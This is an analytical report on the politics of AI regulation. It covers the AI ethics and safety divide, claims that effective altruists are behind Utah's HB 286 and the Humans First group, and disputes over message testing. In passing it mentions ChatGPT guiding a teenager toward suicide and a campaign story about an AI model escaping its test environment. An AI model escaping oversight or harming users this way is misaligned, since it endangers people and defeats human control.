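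Gebru and Torres recommend working on systems with defined tasks, for which researchers can develop safety protocols. An engineer can check a program that reads X-rays against a specification, but nobody has a specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This advice does not depend on the history of the TESCREAL ideologies. That history is a weaker reason to reject other people's worries, because an idea with ugly origins can still be true. Bristow and colleagues add that the critics of TESCREAL themselves recognize that it is uncertain whether AI developers endorse these ideologies.

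The quarrel reached a wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Gebru replied in a joint statement with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on the language-model paper. According to a summary by Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. The critics were also working to reduce the risks of AI, but they disagreed with the letter about which risks came first.

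In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously and agrees with effective altruists about using evidence. But they reject the movement's way of setting priorities, particularly its reliance on expected value, by which even a slim chance of averting extinction outweighs anything that helps only people alive today. This calculation cannot account for the view that human rights limit what may be traded away.

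They also object to the arithmetic because its probabilities are experts' opinions about something that has never happened, rather than measured frequencies. They add that the method may neglect slower routes to disaster that are hard to model. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could then fail to cooperate against an existential threat.

These objections are strong against the version of longtermism that puts the far future first, but weaker against effective altruists in general, who were divided about the far future in the 2024 survey. AlgorithmWatch clearly supports regulation. It wants public participation, "robust guardrails" and assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights, and thinks that highly capable models already need urgent governance.

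Loi and colleagues also thought effective altruism and longtermism suited the political activity allied with Silicon Valley, "especially from the current US administration". A year later, that administration was campaigning against effective altruism.

### Who writes papers with whom

Published research gives a rough measure of how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. (Dani Roytburg is a machine-learning researcher, not the journalist who reported on Sacks.) They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 keywords typical of safety research or 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

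Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match would score 0.75. They classed papers that scored 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959) and the rest as mixed (only 609). They then built a co-authorship network, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

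Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. Among those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. Together with the previous percentage, these figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have joined one of each, so the two fields were more separate than chance would explain.

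The 47%, 36% and 17% add up to 100%, which leaves no room for authors who belong to both fields. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 regular contributors in the network, or 51%, had mixed records. A single keyword from the other field's list was enough to make a record mixed, so some of these authors may have done little work in that field. Still, the calculation behind the 83% figure must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one field.

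Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the fields runs through a small number of people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration isn't due to the divide. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network.

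Co-authorship is a poor guide to political alliances. People often write together because they share a laboratory, a supervisor or a grant, and they can do so even if they disagree about every bill. Professors who have never written a paper together can also sign the same letter to a legislature. The keywords identify a paper's topic, not its authors' beliefs, so an engineer who studies how to stop chatbots from leaking passwords could count as a safety researcher without having heard of effective altruism. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network misses influence through citations, and that they left out preprints and company reports. Their results are good evidence against the idea that everyone who studies the dangers of AI belongs to one research community, but they don't show who supported SB 1047 or why.

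Silva and Oduro instead studied the content of the research, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because each paper could have only one label and Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups. Safety papers could still have mentioned who gets hurt, but only 8 of the 2,182 mentioned race, and none made it central.

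Silva and Oduro think the growth of safety research has drawn policymakers away from harms to the public and toward catastrophic risks. Their examples include 2025 documents from the governors of California and New York, who signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act that year. Silva and Oduro think this kind of policy concentrates on the wrong harms, so they are not recruits to a campaign for such laws.

### Opponents who put ethics and safety together

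Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website in October 2023. In the section "The Enemy", he described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that had gone on for six decades "under varying names". He listed twelve of the names, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" (moderating online platforms), "sustainability" and "risk management".

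Andreessen did not mention effective altruism in that section, and he wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. But he clearly implied a grouping by presenting existential risk and tech ethics as two names for one campaign. Seven months earlier, ethics researchers had publicly attacked the pause letter for its focus on existential risk. He dated the campaign back six decades, to 1963, which is too early for either group. Effective altruism did not begin until 2009.

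In *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Axios called a passage in the manifesto a literal enemies list and said Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped after describing the deaths that AI could prevent.

In September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online linked AI safety to efforts against online disinformation, describing some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from that field. One of its examples is Aviv Ovadya, a former German Marshall Fund fellow. In 2021 Ovadya had sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to restoring or banning Donald Trump's account, such as delaying his posts for seven days or making people answer comprehension questions before they saw content that broke Facebook's rules. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in involving the public in setting rules for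 AI.

The foundation's case against Ovadya is about speech and government ties, and nothing in it shows that he is an effective altruist, though it is reasonable to ask someone with his record how he thinks chatbots should treat politicians. Bristow and colleagues cite both the OpenAI grants and the AI & Democracy Foundation, which Ovadya founded, as examples of work that could keep any single community from gaining too much power over AI.

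Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* applied the label outright. It said that when effective altruists want to regulate speech, they "call it safety", and that the word can mean protecting children one moment and suppressing politically inconvenient output the next. Concern about what AI systems output about particular groups of people is much more typical of AI ethics than of effective altruism, so the article attributed to the movement a cause held largely by its critics.

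### Critics who use the label just as broadly

Some critics of effective altruism in AI ethics apply the label almost as broadly as Sankar did. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published on 18 September 2026, four days after Sankar's article, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres's stated reason was that Dario Amodei had been among the very first effective altruists. That would be a personal tie, but it is weak evidence for a claim about a whole company, especially one whose president says she does not identify with the term.

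The label TESCREAL covers even more people because it groups seven ideologies. Bristow and colleagues cite Emily Bender for the claim that all concerns about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. Taken literally, that claim would apply to anyone who has worried that an AI system might not do what its makers intended.

In a passage about the beliefs of the TESCREAL group, Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Ethics researchers have good reason to dispute that ranking, but the quotation only shows which danger Hinton fears more. It does not tie him to effective altruism or to any of the other six ideologies.

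Loi and colleagues make a narrower claim, but they infer influence from employment, as the movement's opponents on the right do. They report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They say this demonstrates "direct institutional influence channels". The fellowship did create a channel, but they offer no evidence that Katz changed anything Heinrich did.

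Writers outside AI ethics have done the same. In *EA Safety*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) relabeled the whole rationalist community the "EA formation", though by his own account it began with a blog around 2006 or 2007, at least two years before effective altruism existed.

Torres and Sankar want very different things from AI policy, and nothing suggests that one borrowed from the other. But a reader who believes Torres that the fear of extinction is a cult's doctrine may readily believe Sankar that a bill about catastrophic risk is the cult's work.

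### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues call the split between ethics and safety a "false binary", although they accept that some of the disagreements are real. The deepest is probably about whether AI will escape human control. The safety camp generally thinks developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while the ethics camp thinks this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how to divide money and attention and whether to assume the other side is arguing in good faith. The camps also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future ones, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the greatest burdens.

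But people also disagree about many other questions, such as whether AI companies have too much power, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the industry profits from talk of extinction. Their answers do not divide them neatly into two camps. Bristow and colleagues list open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people from poorer countries among the groups that the two stereotypes leave out. The large number of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network supports their argument.

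Their own evidence is less systematic. In their extended abstract, they acknowledge drawing heavily on press reports, personal blogs and social media posts, and they give no count to support their belief that most people in the field want to bridge the divide. One of their warnings has held up well, though. In 2024 they wrote that partisan politics had not yet entirely taken over the dispute but might.

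Connor Williams's view fits neither stereotype. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, a November 2026 article in the magazine AI Frontiers, he argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. Like Gebru, he thinks the movement is on the wrong side of the fight with the industry, but he also takes the prospect of AI replacing humanity more seriously than many ethics researchers do.

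AI Frontiers also published an essay by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. His center's funding tie evidently did not keep him from attacking utilitarianism, which many people associate with effective altruism.

The closeness that worries Williams is real, as Karnofsky's move to Anthropic illustrates. But groups funded by the movement have not always sided with the companies. In 2024 some of them backed SB 1047 while Anthropic withheld its support. It is less clear whether they would back a bill that Anthropic actively opposed. Torres expects the company's stock-market listing to bring billions of dollars to effective altruism, which would give the movement a much larger stake in Anthropic's success than it had in 2024.

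## Child-safety groups: the case of Utah's HB 286

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, introduced HB 286, which combined rules for the most capable AI models with protections for children. The White House opposed it, and it died without a floor vote. Critics then accused its backers of using child safety as a cover for effective altruist regulation. The bill's text, the minutes of its hearing and the White House memo are public, so this accusation is easier to check than most.

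### What the bill required and how it died

Fiefia had been a sales manager at Google and at the software company Workday. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in his first year as a legislator he wrote a law that requires social media companies to let users move their data to rival services. TechBuzz News (2026) presents HB 286 as the next step in Utah's efforts to regulate such companies.

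Most of the duties in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the bill's formal title, fell on companies that had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue of at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to:

- publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage;
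- publish and follow a child protection plan, if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents to Utah's AI office within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if a catastrophic-type incident put lives in imminent danger;
- send the office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally.

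The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. A company's first violation could cost it up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million.

Fiefia opened the committee hearing on 27 January with the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide with guidance from ChatGPT, as Cabrera (2026) reported. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven people who then spoke in favor, one a resident and six from groups such as Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US. Two organizations opposed the bill: TechNet, an industry association, and the Abundance Institute, a Utah group that favors lighter regulation. The institute's May Kennedy said she supported transparency and protecting children but found the bill's definitions too vague, according to Deseret News (2026). The committee approved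 the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

The House put the bill on hold on 5 February, as FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* records. A week later the White House sent the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which officials said they were "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" but gave no details. On 15 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had for two weeks been urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so the pressure may have begun before the House put it on hold.

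The opposition surprised some supporters because Trump's executive order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. Michael McKell, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER (2026), a local radio station, asked.

Utah's legislative leaders gave clearer reasons. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time to consider the rest. Cullimore said that Utah regulated particular uses of AI, while HB 286 would shape the underlying technology. Melissa McKay, who had testified for the bill as president of the Digital Childhood Institute, blamed the White House. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), she said the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting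 opinions" to doom the bill.

HB 286 never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died there. BillTrack50 shows that the House filed it among its own bills not passed on 6 March. The defeat did Fiefia little harm at home. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. In September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked Congress for two measures that HB 286 had proposed, whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

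### The accusation and the records

The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* alleges that a network of "leftist" operatives connected to effective altruism recruited a freshman Republican legislator, presented a California-style bill as child protection and nearly passed it before anyone asked who was paying.

The strongest evidence concerns the Secure AI Project. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, helped Fiefia present the bill to the committee. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that the project also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist and helped commission polling. The project has a personal tie to effective altruism through its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, who used to work at Open Philanthropy. The Examiner also describes Howie Lempel as the project's policy director. Lempel, unlike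 Wisor, had worked at Open Philanthropy for about a year. The Dossier calls the campaign "Moskovitz-funded", but the project does not publish its donors, so it is unknown whether it has a funding tie.

The project was open about its part in the bill. The launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, quoted the project's senior policy analyst and described its mission.

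The announcement also said that 90% of Utah voters supported requiring AI developers to adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". The question combined the two goals, so the result doesn't measure how many voters supported managing critical risks alone. Deseret News obtained a more useful poll by Public Opinion Strategies, in which more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of the bill. If the pollsters asked about the components separately, the frontier-model rules were popular on their own.

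The Dossier also emphasizes a $10,000 donation to Fiefia's campaign from Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, five days before he introduced the bill. "The timing was not a coincidence," it says. The donation is a good reason to ask about Encode's influence, but it doesn't explain the bill well, because the Secure AI Project's analyst had registered as a lobbyist in Utah the previous October. That suggests work on AI legislation there was under way long before the donation. Encode later paid for a mass-texting campaign that urged voters to defend the bill against "an unelected White House bureaucrat".

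Encode's own connection to effective altruism is weaker. The Dossier claims an indirect funding tie, saying that Encode gets money from the Future of Life Institute, which gets money from a donor network centered on Dustin Moskovitz. The Examiner found other donors. Encode's founder said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, and Encode's 2024 tax filings show $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. The Examiner used these grants and Beckstead's career to tie the bill to the Left. It did not mention effective altruism.

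Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor who campaigns for AI regulation, spoke at the hearing for about four minutes. He said he worried about his three children growing up among "amoral AI businesses" and that making money was the only principle guiding the technology. According to The Dossier, he had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2017 with William MacAskill, and his wife, Tasha McCauley, had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, which funds the Centre for Effective Altruism. McCauley was also one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Listeners might reasonably have wanted to know about both the talk and the board seat, though only the board seat is a personal tie.

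Gordon-Levitt was already in Utah for the Sundance Film Festival, as he explained in HITRECORD's *Child Safety Before Profit*, although The Dossier suggests that he made the trip to testify. Deseret News reported that national groups working on the bill had introduced him to Fiefia, so The Dossier is right that the bill's backers arranged the appearance. But Gordon-Levitt had taken up the subject earlier. In September 2025 he made a video with the New York Times calling Meta's chatbot dangerous for children, and in December he was a featured speaker at Utah's AI summit, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Acclaimed Actor, Filmmaker, and Entrepreneur Joseph Gordon-Levitt Joins 2025 Utah AI Summit*.

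### The parents and local groups

Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Ogden, Utah, became involved in AI regulation after her son Mason died by suicide in November 2022. TikTok had shown him more and more videos about suicide over two weeks, and she believes its recommendation algorithm was responsible for his death. She has since gone to court and lobbied state and federal lawmakers across the country. In early 2026, she and eight other parents whose children had died or come to harm after using AI-driven platforms asked Utah's leaders to reconsider HB 286.

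The bill would not have covered the feed that DeSerio blames for her son's death, because its child protections applied only to chatbots. She supported it because she thought legislators were repeating with AI the mistake they had made with social media. "There is not a parent in America that can outsmart an algorithm," she told Deseret News.

Judging by their names, other groups at the hearing, such as Smartphone Free Childhood US and Tame Your Tech, had probably also started with phones and social media. Neither The Dossier nor the Examiner reports that any of them received money from effective altruist donors. The co-executive director of Encode, a national group, told the Examiner that it had worked with "survivor parents" in Utah. That may have helped the parents reach legislators, but it does not explain why DeSerio had already been campaigning for three years.

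| Person or group | Part in the campaign | Tie to effective altruism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure AI Project | Helped present the bill, lobbied and polled | Personal; funding unknown |
| Encode | Donated to Fiefia, paid for polling and texts | Coalition; also funding, if The Dossier is right |
| Doug Fiefia | Sponsored the bill | Coalition |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Testified | Coalition; his wife has a personal tie |
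| Parents' and children's groups | Testified | Coalition |
| DeSerio and eight other parents | Wrote to the state's leaders | Coalition at most |

### Was child safety a cover?

The accusation is partly fair, because the rules for frontier models came first and child protection was added to them. The Dossier says HB 286 copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and Axios also noted the resemblance. The two share their main thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Fiefia said other states had considered AI transparency bills, but Utah's was the first to include child safety.

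The added part also covered fewer companies than a parent might have assumed. Only large frontier developers needed a child protection plan, so a smaller company could have run a companion chatbot used by millions of teenagers without writing one. Coverage depended on the amount of computing power used in training, which is an unlikely starting point for a law designed only to protect children.

Still, the bill's backers were open about the frontier-model rules, which counts against the claim that child safety was a cover for them. The launch announcement said the bill would "help guard against the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and its headline mentioned both children and the public. In the bill's text, the public safety plan comes before the child protection plan. The child provisions were also enforceable, since a company would have faced the same penalties for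 breaking a promise in either plan. They would have covered companies like OpenAI, whose chatbot Fiefia had described at the hearing.

Utah's leaders could also support child protection without HB 286's other provisions. They backed HB 438, another of Fiefia's bills, which would stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm and require them to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The House had already passed it when Schultz said that HB 286 would probably not get a floor vote. Schultz objected that HB 286 went beyond protecting children, and legislators could address that objection by passing HB 438 and debating frontier models separately. DeSerio welcomed the narrower bills but thought that without HB 286 they lacked a basic framework for transparency. She and the Secure AI Project could want the same disclosure rules for different reasons.

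### A bill about children alone

California's AB 1064 is a clearer test of whether child safety is a cover for effective altruism, because it included no rules for frontier models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots had safeguards against encouraging self-harm, eating disorders or illegal activity, having sexual conversations, or giving mental health advice. According to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025), more than two dozen organizations supported it, including California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego.

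Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, has reviewed films, games and websites for parents since 2003, about six years before effective altruism began. The American Academy of Pediatrics published a clinical report on children and social media in 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Both groups came to see that technology companies could harm children independently of anyone in AI safety.

Encode also supported AB 1064, so someone looking for a connection could link the pediatricians to it through the coalition behind the bill. That link wouldn't explain why the pediatricians joined. A pediatrician who treats self-harm has an obvious reason to care what a chatbot tells a 14-year-old.

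Child-safety groups have also disagreed with each other about how to deal with the industry. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced a joint ballot measure on children and chatbots. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two former allies of Common Sense Media objected that the measure's focus on "severe harms" would overlook emotional distress and shield companies from liability. The dispute was about how much to concede to OpenAI, not about the risk of human extinction.

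### Andrew Ng and the tested message

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047, made a more careful version of the accusation in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), a late-March letter in a newsletter. He wrote that an "anti-AI coalition" was surveying the public to find whatever messages would turn people against AI. He said warnings of extinction had largely failed, but harm to children was among the messages that moved people to act. He objected to people who promote whichever fear is working, but said he respected those with a sincere concern about a specific effect of AI and that, as a father, he cared deeply about children's welfare. Ng did not name HB 286 or any child-safety group.

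Ng relied on a study by a British group that he found through Nirit Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, AI Panic. The study was probably *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, which appears in Reletter's listing of her recent issues, *AI PANIC*. Ng mentions that environmental messages did well in it, so it is different from an earlier study of American voters that supports his argument even better.

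That earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which had surveyed public attitudes to AI in five countries that June. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. This prevents people from rating every message highly, but it only ranks the messages against each other and does not show that anyone would sign a petition.

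Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied less than those for any other theme. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, which made children the more promising theme for a political campaign.

Trippenbach and colleagues start from the danger of catastrophe, conclude that the public will not respond to it, and openly recommend building support for AI regulation through worries that people already have. They note that a vivid case like Adam Raine's can make such deaths seem more common than they are, yet they recommend stories of this kind "regardless of how common they may be". This is strong evidence for Ng's claim that some safety campaigners choose their themes for effect.

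The practice has continued. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups held that summer, recommends a story that starts with current problems, including harm to children, moves to an AI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with catastrophe.

The dates limit how much this research can explain. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey six weeks after supporters of AB 1064 sent their letter, and nearly three years after Mason's death. The survey came before HB 286, so it could have encouraged someone to add child protection to a frontier-model bill. But the news about Raine, which broke in August 2025, could have done the same, and the researchers credit that news with a surge of public interest in regulating AI. There is no evidence that Fiefia or the Secure AI Project used the survey.

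A campaigner can also test a message and sincerely believe it. Suppose a hospital charity finds that photographs of sick children raise more money than survival statistics, and puts the photographs on its posters. The charity is still sincere about treating the children, but it misleads donors if they come away believing that most of its patients are children, or if it spends the money on something else. Common Sense Media also commissions polls, including one against the state-law moratorium (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025). On the other side in Utah, the Sutherland Institute (2026) used a survey to argue for leaving more to parents. In its poll, 80% of voters said that monitoring a child's AI use was mainly the parents' job, though 87% also wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses.

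Ng proposed asking whether a group's position is consistent or whether it promotes whatever will sway the public at a given moment, which is a better test than whether the group has done polling. Encode does fairly well on this test. It supported AB 1064, which had no frontier-model rules, and the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes that President Trump signed. The Secure AI Project is harder to judge. Its self-description in the HB 286 announcement mentions "severe harm from advanced AI" but not children. If it also put money and lobbyists behind bills like HB 438, that would be much better evidence of a lasting interest in child safety than anything it said about HB 286.

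## Populist conservatives: the case of Humans First

Humans First is an advocacy group led by Trump supporters. It wants strict limits on AI and organizes protests against data centers. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks runs, incorporated it in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money. Its critics call it a front for effective altruists. They are largely right about where the organization came from, but its origin is weak evidence of what its leaders believe and almost no evidence about the people who attend its protests.

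The fullest account of the group is Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, from August 2026. Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, is Coefficient Giving, which has also given CAIS more than $10 million. In Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI accused the publication's backers of "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". The funding is a good reason to check Transformer's account against others. The main facts about the group's origin also appear elsewhere, including in articles that attack the group, and some of Transformer's findings are awkward for CAIS.

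### From *War Room* to the relaunch

Joe Allen, a former concert stage rigger, spent five years discussing technology on Steve Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, mostly to warn against transhumanism. By May 2025 he was summing up his view of AI as "Humans First", and around then he began thinking about a movement that would unite Bannon's audience and disaffected liberals.

That same year, Allen met Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the managing director of CAIS. He says they started discussing a new group in the summer. Allen did not expect AI to destroy humanity, and he thought the "doomers" exaggerated. But he found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on, and he agreed with them that conservatives would change their minds if someone explained the issue.

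Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group. It was nonpartisan at first, with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing. CAIS staff asked people at other safety groups who could lead the right wing, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI recommended Amy Kremer.

Kremer had been an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and had founded several organizations supporting Trump. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

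Humans First launched publicly in March. Spitfire News reported that the group held its first town halls in Florida, where it was campaigning for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. Later that month, close to 75 people met in a Manhattan church hall, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The organizers wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, and from the companies' largest investors. Anthropic's inclusion is hard to explain if the group existed to serve Anthropic's interests.

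Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play". Sacks's post received more than 21 million views, according to X. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, called the essay "troubling".

A month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right operate too differently to share an organization. In Transformer's assessment, the attacks also played a significant part, since several of the critics had influence with the president. The left wing began to split off as a separate organization, and McCoy left. Allen also left, because he had wanted a nonpartisan movement.

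### The astroturf charge

An astroturf campaign looks like a spontaneous citizens' movement, but an undisclosed sponsor runs it. Schachtel, who also advises the pro-industry group Innovation Council Action, made the charge at length in the Dossier. He argued that effective altruists needed an organization that did not look like theirs to win support on the right, because their donors were Bay Area progressives and conservatives distrusted their institutions.

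Schachtel had some good evidence. He found that the group's website did not mention the CAIS employees who had founded it, and that its early Instagram account showed almost only staff of organizations aligned with effective altruism. He also described how Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had courted Allen with invitations to a private meeting in Manhattan and then to a January 2026 conference in New Orleans, where about 90 political and civic leaders worked on a joint statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. When Humans First became openly conservative, Schachtel wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement.

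The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, described a similar pattern across the field, saying the movement's organizations had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover" while their donors, staff and policies remained Democratic. Safety campaigners do openly spend money on persuading conservatives. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported one such effort by a group that Anthropic had given $20 million.

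The third piece of evidence came from Parker Thayer, an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog that studies nonprofits. In June he noticed from Humans First's privacy policy that the group used Action Network, an organizing platform for progressive causes. In *Fake MAGA?*, published by the Daily Wire, Berrien doubted that a genuinely conservative organization would choose such a platform or even qualify to use it.

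Thayer's discovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because Humans First had a left wing until April and may have kept the software. Berrien also got the order of events wrong. He presented the group's nonpartisan self-description as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the nonpartisan description came first. The progressive organizers he cited from NBC's report belonged to the group before its relaunch.

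Schachtel's account of the founding is much better supported. CAIS staff incorporated the group, looked for a conservative to lead it and lent it money. By August the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. The group did not answer Transformer's question about other funders. A lender can have a good deal of influence over a young organization, particularly one with no other funders.

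The group did disclose some of this to reporters, however. In March, Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organizers, told NBC about both the loan and CAIS's role in incubating the group. An organizer also told Spitfire News about the incubation when its reporter asked where the money came from. Critics can fairly complain that the group's early web pages did not mention this, but "undisclosed sponsor" is a less accurate description of what the group told reporters.

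It is also unclear who has run the group since April, which would depend on the terms of the loan and who sits on the board. Schachtel treated the group's original alliance of left and right as evidence of deception, then treated its break with the left as a cosmetic change. If both count against the group, it could have done little to convince him that it was genuine.

### What the $5.9 billion paid for

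Bull Moose's best-known figure is $5.9 billion, the amount that the donor network it criticized had supposedly already spent. The group's president, Buzzetti, rounded this to $6 billion in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* and said the money had gone "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

The summary of Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Coefficient Giving's grants at $3.9 billion. Those grants appear to make up about 66% of the report's $5.9 billion total and to include nearly everything the organization had given to any cause. According to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*, it had directed just over $4 billion in grants by June 2025, across global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Bull Moose's total would therefore count money for bednets in Malawi in the same way as money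 for Democratic political advertisements.

The definition of the network is also broad. It includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who are much better known as Democratic donors than as effective altruists, and the Tides Foundation, which supports many progressive causes.

Bull Moose's figure for political giving is more useful. The group says that 99.8% of the network's $611 million in political donations went to Democrats, as did all $135 million of Moskovitz's. A Republican legislator would have good reason to ask what else such donors want. But the figure does not show that any of this money reached Humans First.

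Pixel Envy notes that Bull Moose shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million.

### Kremer's reply

Kremer denied taking any money from Moskovitz. "I don't know who he is," she told the Examiner. She added that he had not donated to CAIS for several years and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined.

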